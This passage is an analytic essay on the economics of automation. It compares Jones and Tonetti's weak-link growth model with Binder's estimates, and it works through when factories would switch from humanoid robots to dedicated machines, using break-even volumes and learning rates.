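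Jones and Tonetti consider an economy in which machines can never do 5% of tasks. Under their formula, output rises 3.6-fold if productivity at the other 95% becomes infinite, and growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve at the remaining 5%. Binder expects room for 20-fold growth in almost the same case.

Most of the difference arises because the formula leaves the output of the remaining tasks unchanged, while Binder moves all the freed workers into them. If people did all tasks today, the last 5% could then have 20 times as many workers. But Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already did 81% of tasks in 2023. If workers are spread evenly over the other 19%, moving them all into the last 5% gives those tasks only 3.8 times as many workers. Binder's 20-fold figure is right if people keep one in 20 of the tasks they do now, but far too high if they keep one in 20 of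 all tasks.

Which tasks remain also matters. Jones and Tonetti's examples include running a kindergarten class, helping a patient with dementia through the night, and rewiring a renovated building. Only the last resembles work that an industrial base needs in order to grow. Binder argues that babysitters and doctors are irrelevant to how fast machines can build more machines. That is a good answer for steel and robots but a weaker one for living standards, because people also want teachers and nurses.

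If machines can do every task, labour is no longer a limit. Jones and Tonetti agree that output is then proportional to capital, as in the formula g = 1/k − d, and that growth becomes explosive if the machines also keep improving. A slow task no longer sets a fixed limit, because the economy can build more of the equipment that does it. Even if the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, the total capital required is the sum of what each task requires, so a slow task affects growth only through the capital it uses.

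But a few slow tasks can still use most of the capital. In the third row of the model's table of changes, some jobs go from needing an eighth of a percent of all capital to needing more than half of it. A task also remains a true weak link if extra equipment can't speed it up. Concrete takes time to harden however many robots are available, and chip production may be equally hard to speed up.

The weak-link argument is most useful for estimating when full automation might arrive. In one simulation, Jones and Tonetti assume AI continues the historical pattern, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In another, they assume machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some tasks. Binder's growth rates start from full automation,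 so the slow start in these simulations doesn't contradict them.

### Robots first, dedicated machines as volumes grow

These results suggest that robots would do the work at first for new products and in new factories, because volumes are small and robots arrive sooner than dedicated machines. As orders grew, dedicated machines would take over one operation after another, and the robots would move to newer products. Existing factories would keep their presses and fillers and use robots mainly for the jobs people do now.

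Forethought also expects many of the first robots to be humanoids, since most equipment is made for human workers, and more specialized machines to follow. Binder expects factories to mount tools directly on robot arms instead of giving robots hands to hold them, which would also make the robots more specialized.

Suppose a bottler uses low-price humanoids to fill 35 million cans a year, a third of the break-even volume for the small 28-valve filler. If sales double every 1.27 years, they will reach the break-even volume in two years. If the filler takes a year to arrive, the bottler should order it after one year, when sales are still about 60 million cans a year. If the bottler waited until the filler was cheaper than the robots, it would spend the following year buying more robots.

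Falling robot prices could delay the switch to dedicated machines, because halving the price of robots doubles the break-even volume. Forethought has collected estimates of how many times production must double before costs halve, and the figure for the whole American economy is three. If robots followed that pattern, orders would rise eightfold while the break-even volume only doubled, so dedicated machines would still take over. But an estimate for robots from ARK Invest, an investment firm that provides no raw data, is one. The break-even volume would then grow as fast as orders, and dedicated machines would never take over unless they also became cheaper.

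Constant redesign could have the same effect. AI that keeps improving products may replace the design of a car door before the factory has used the door's dies for long. A growing economy might also make more kinds of products instead of more of each, which would favor reprogrammable machines such as chip mounters over presses.

Other changes could bring dedicated machines in earlier. If humanoids stay slow or cost $150,000, the break-even volumes are much lower, and the bottler in the example would already be better off with the filler. Faster machine design would also help, most of all for jobs like stamping, where using robots until the machine is ready is so costly.

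Growth may be slower than assumed in the sequence. Binder notes that people now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces. If the four-part economy reinvested only a fifth of its output, it would grow at 0.2/1.6 − 0.08 = 0.045, or 4.5% a year, and take 15 years to double. Production volumes would then take much longer to grow large enough to justify a dedicated machine, but the economy would lose very little by waiting 18 months for one.
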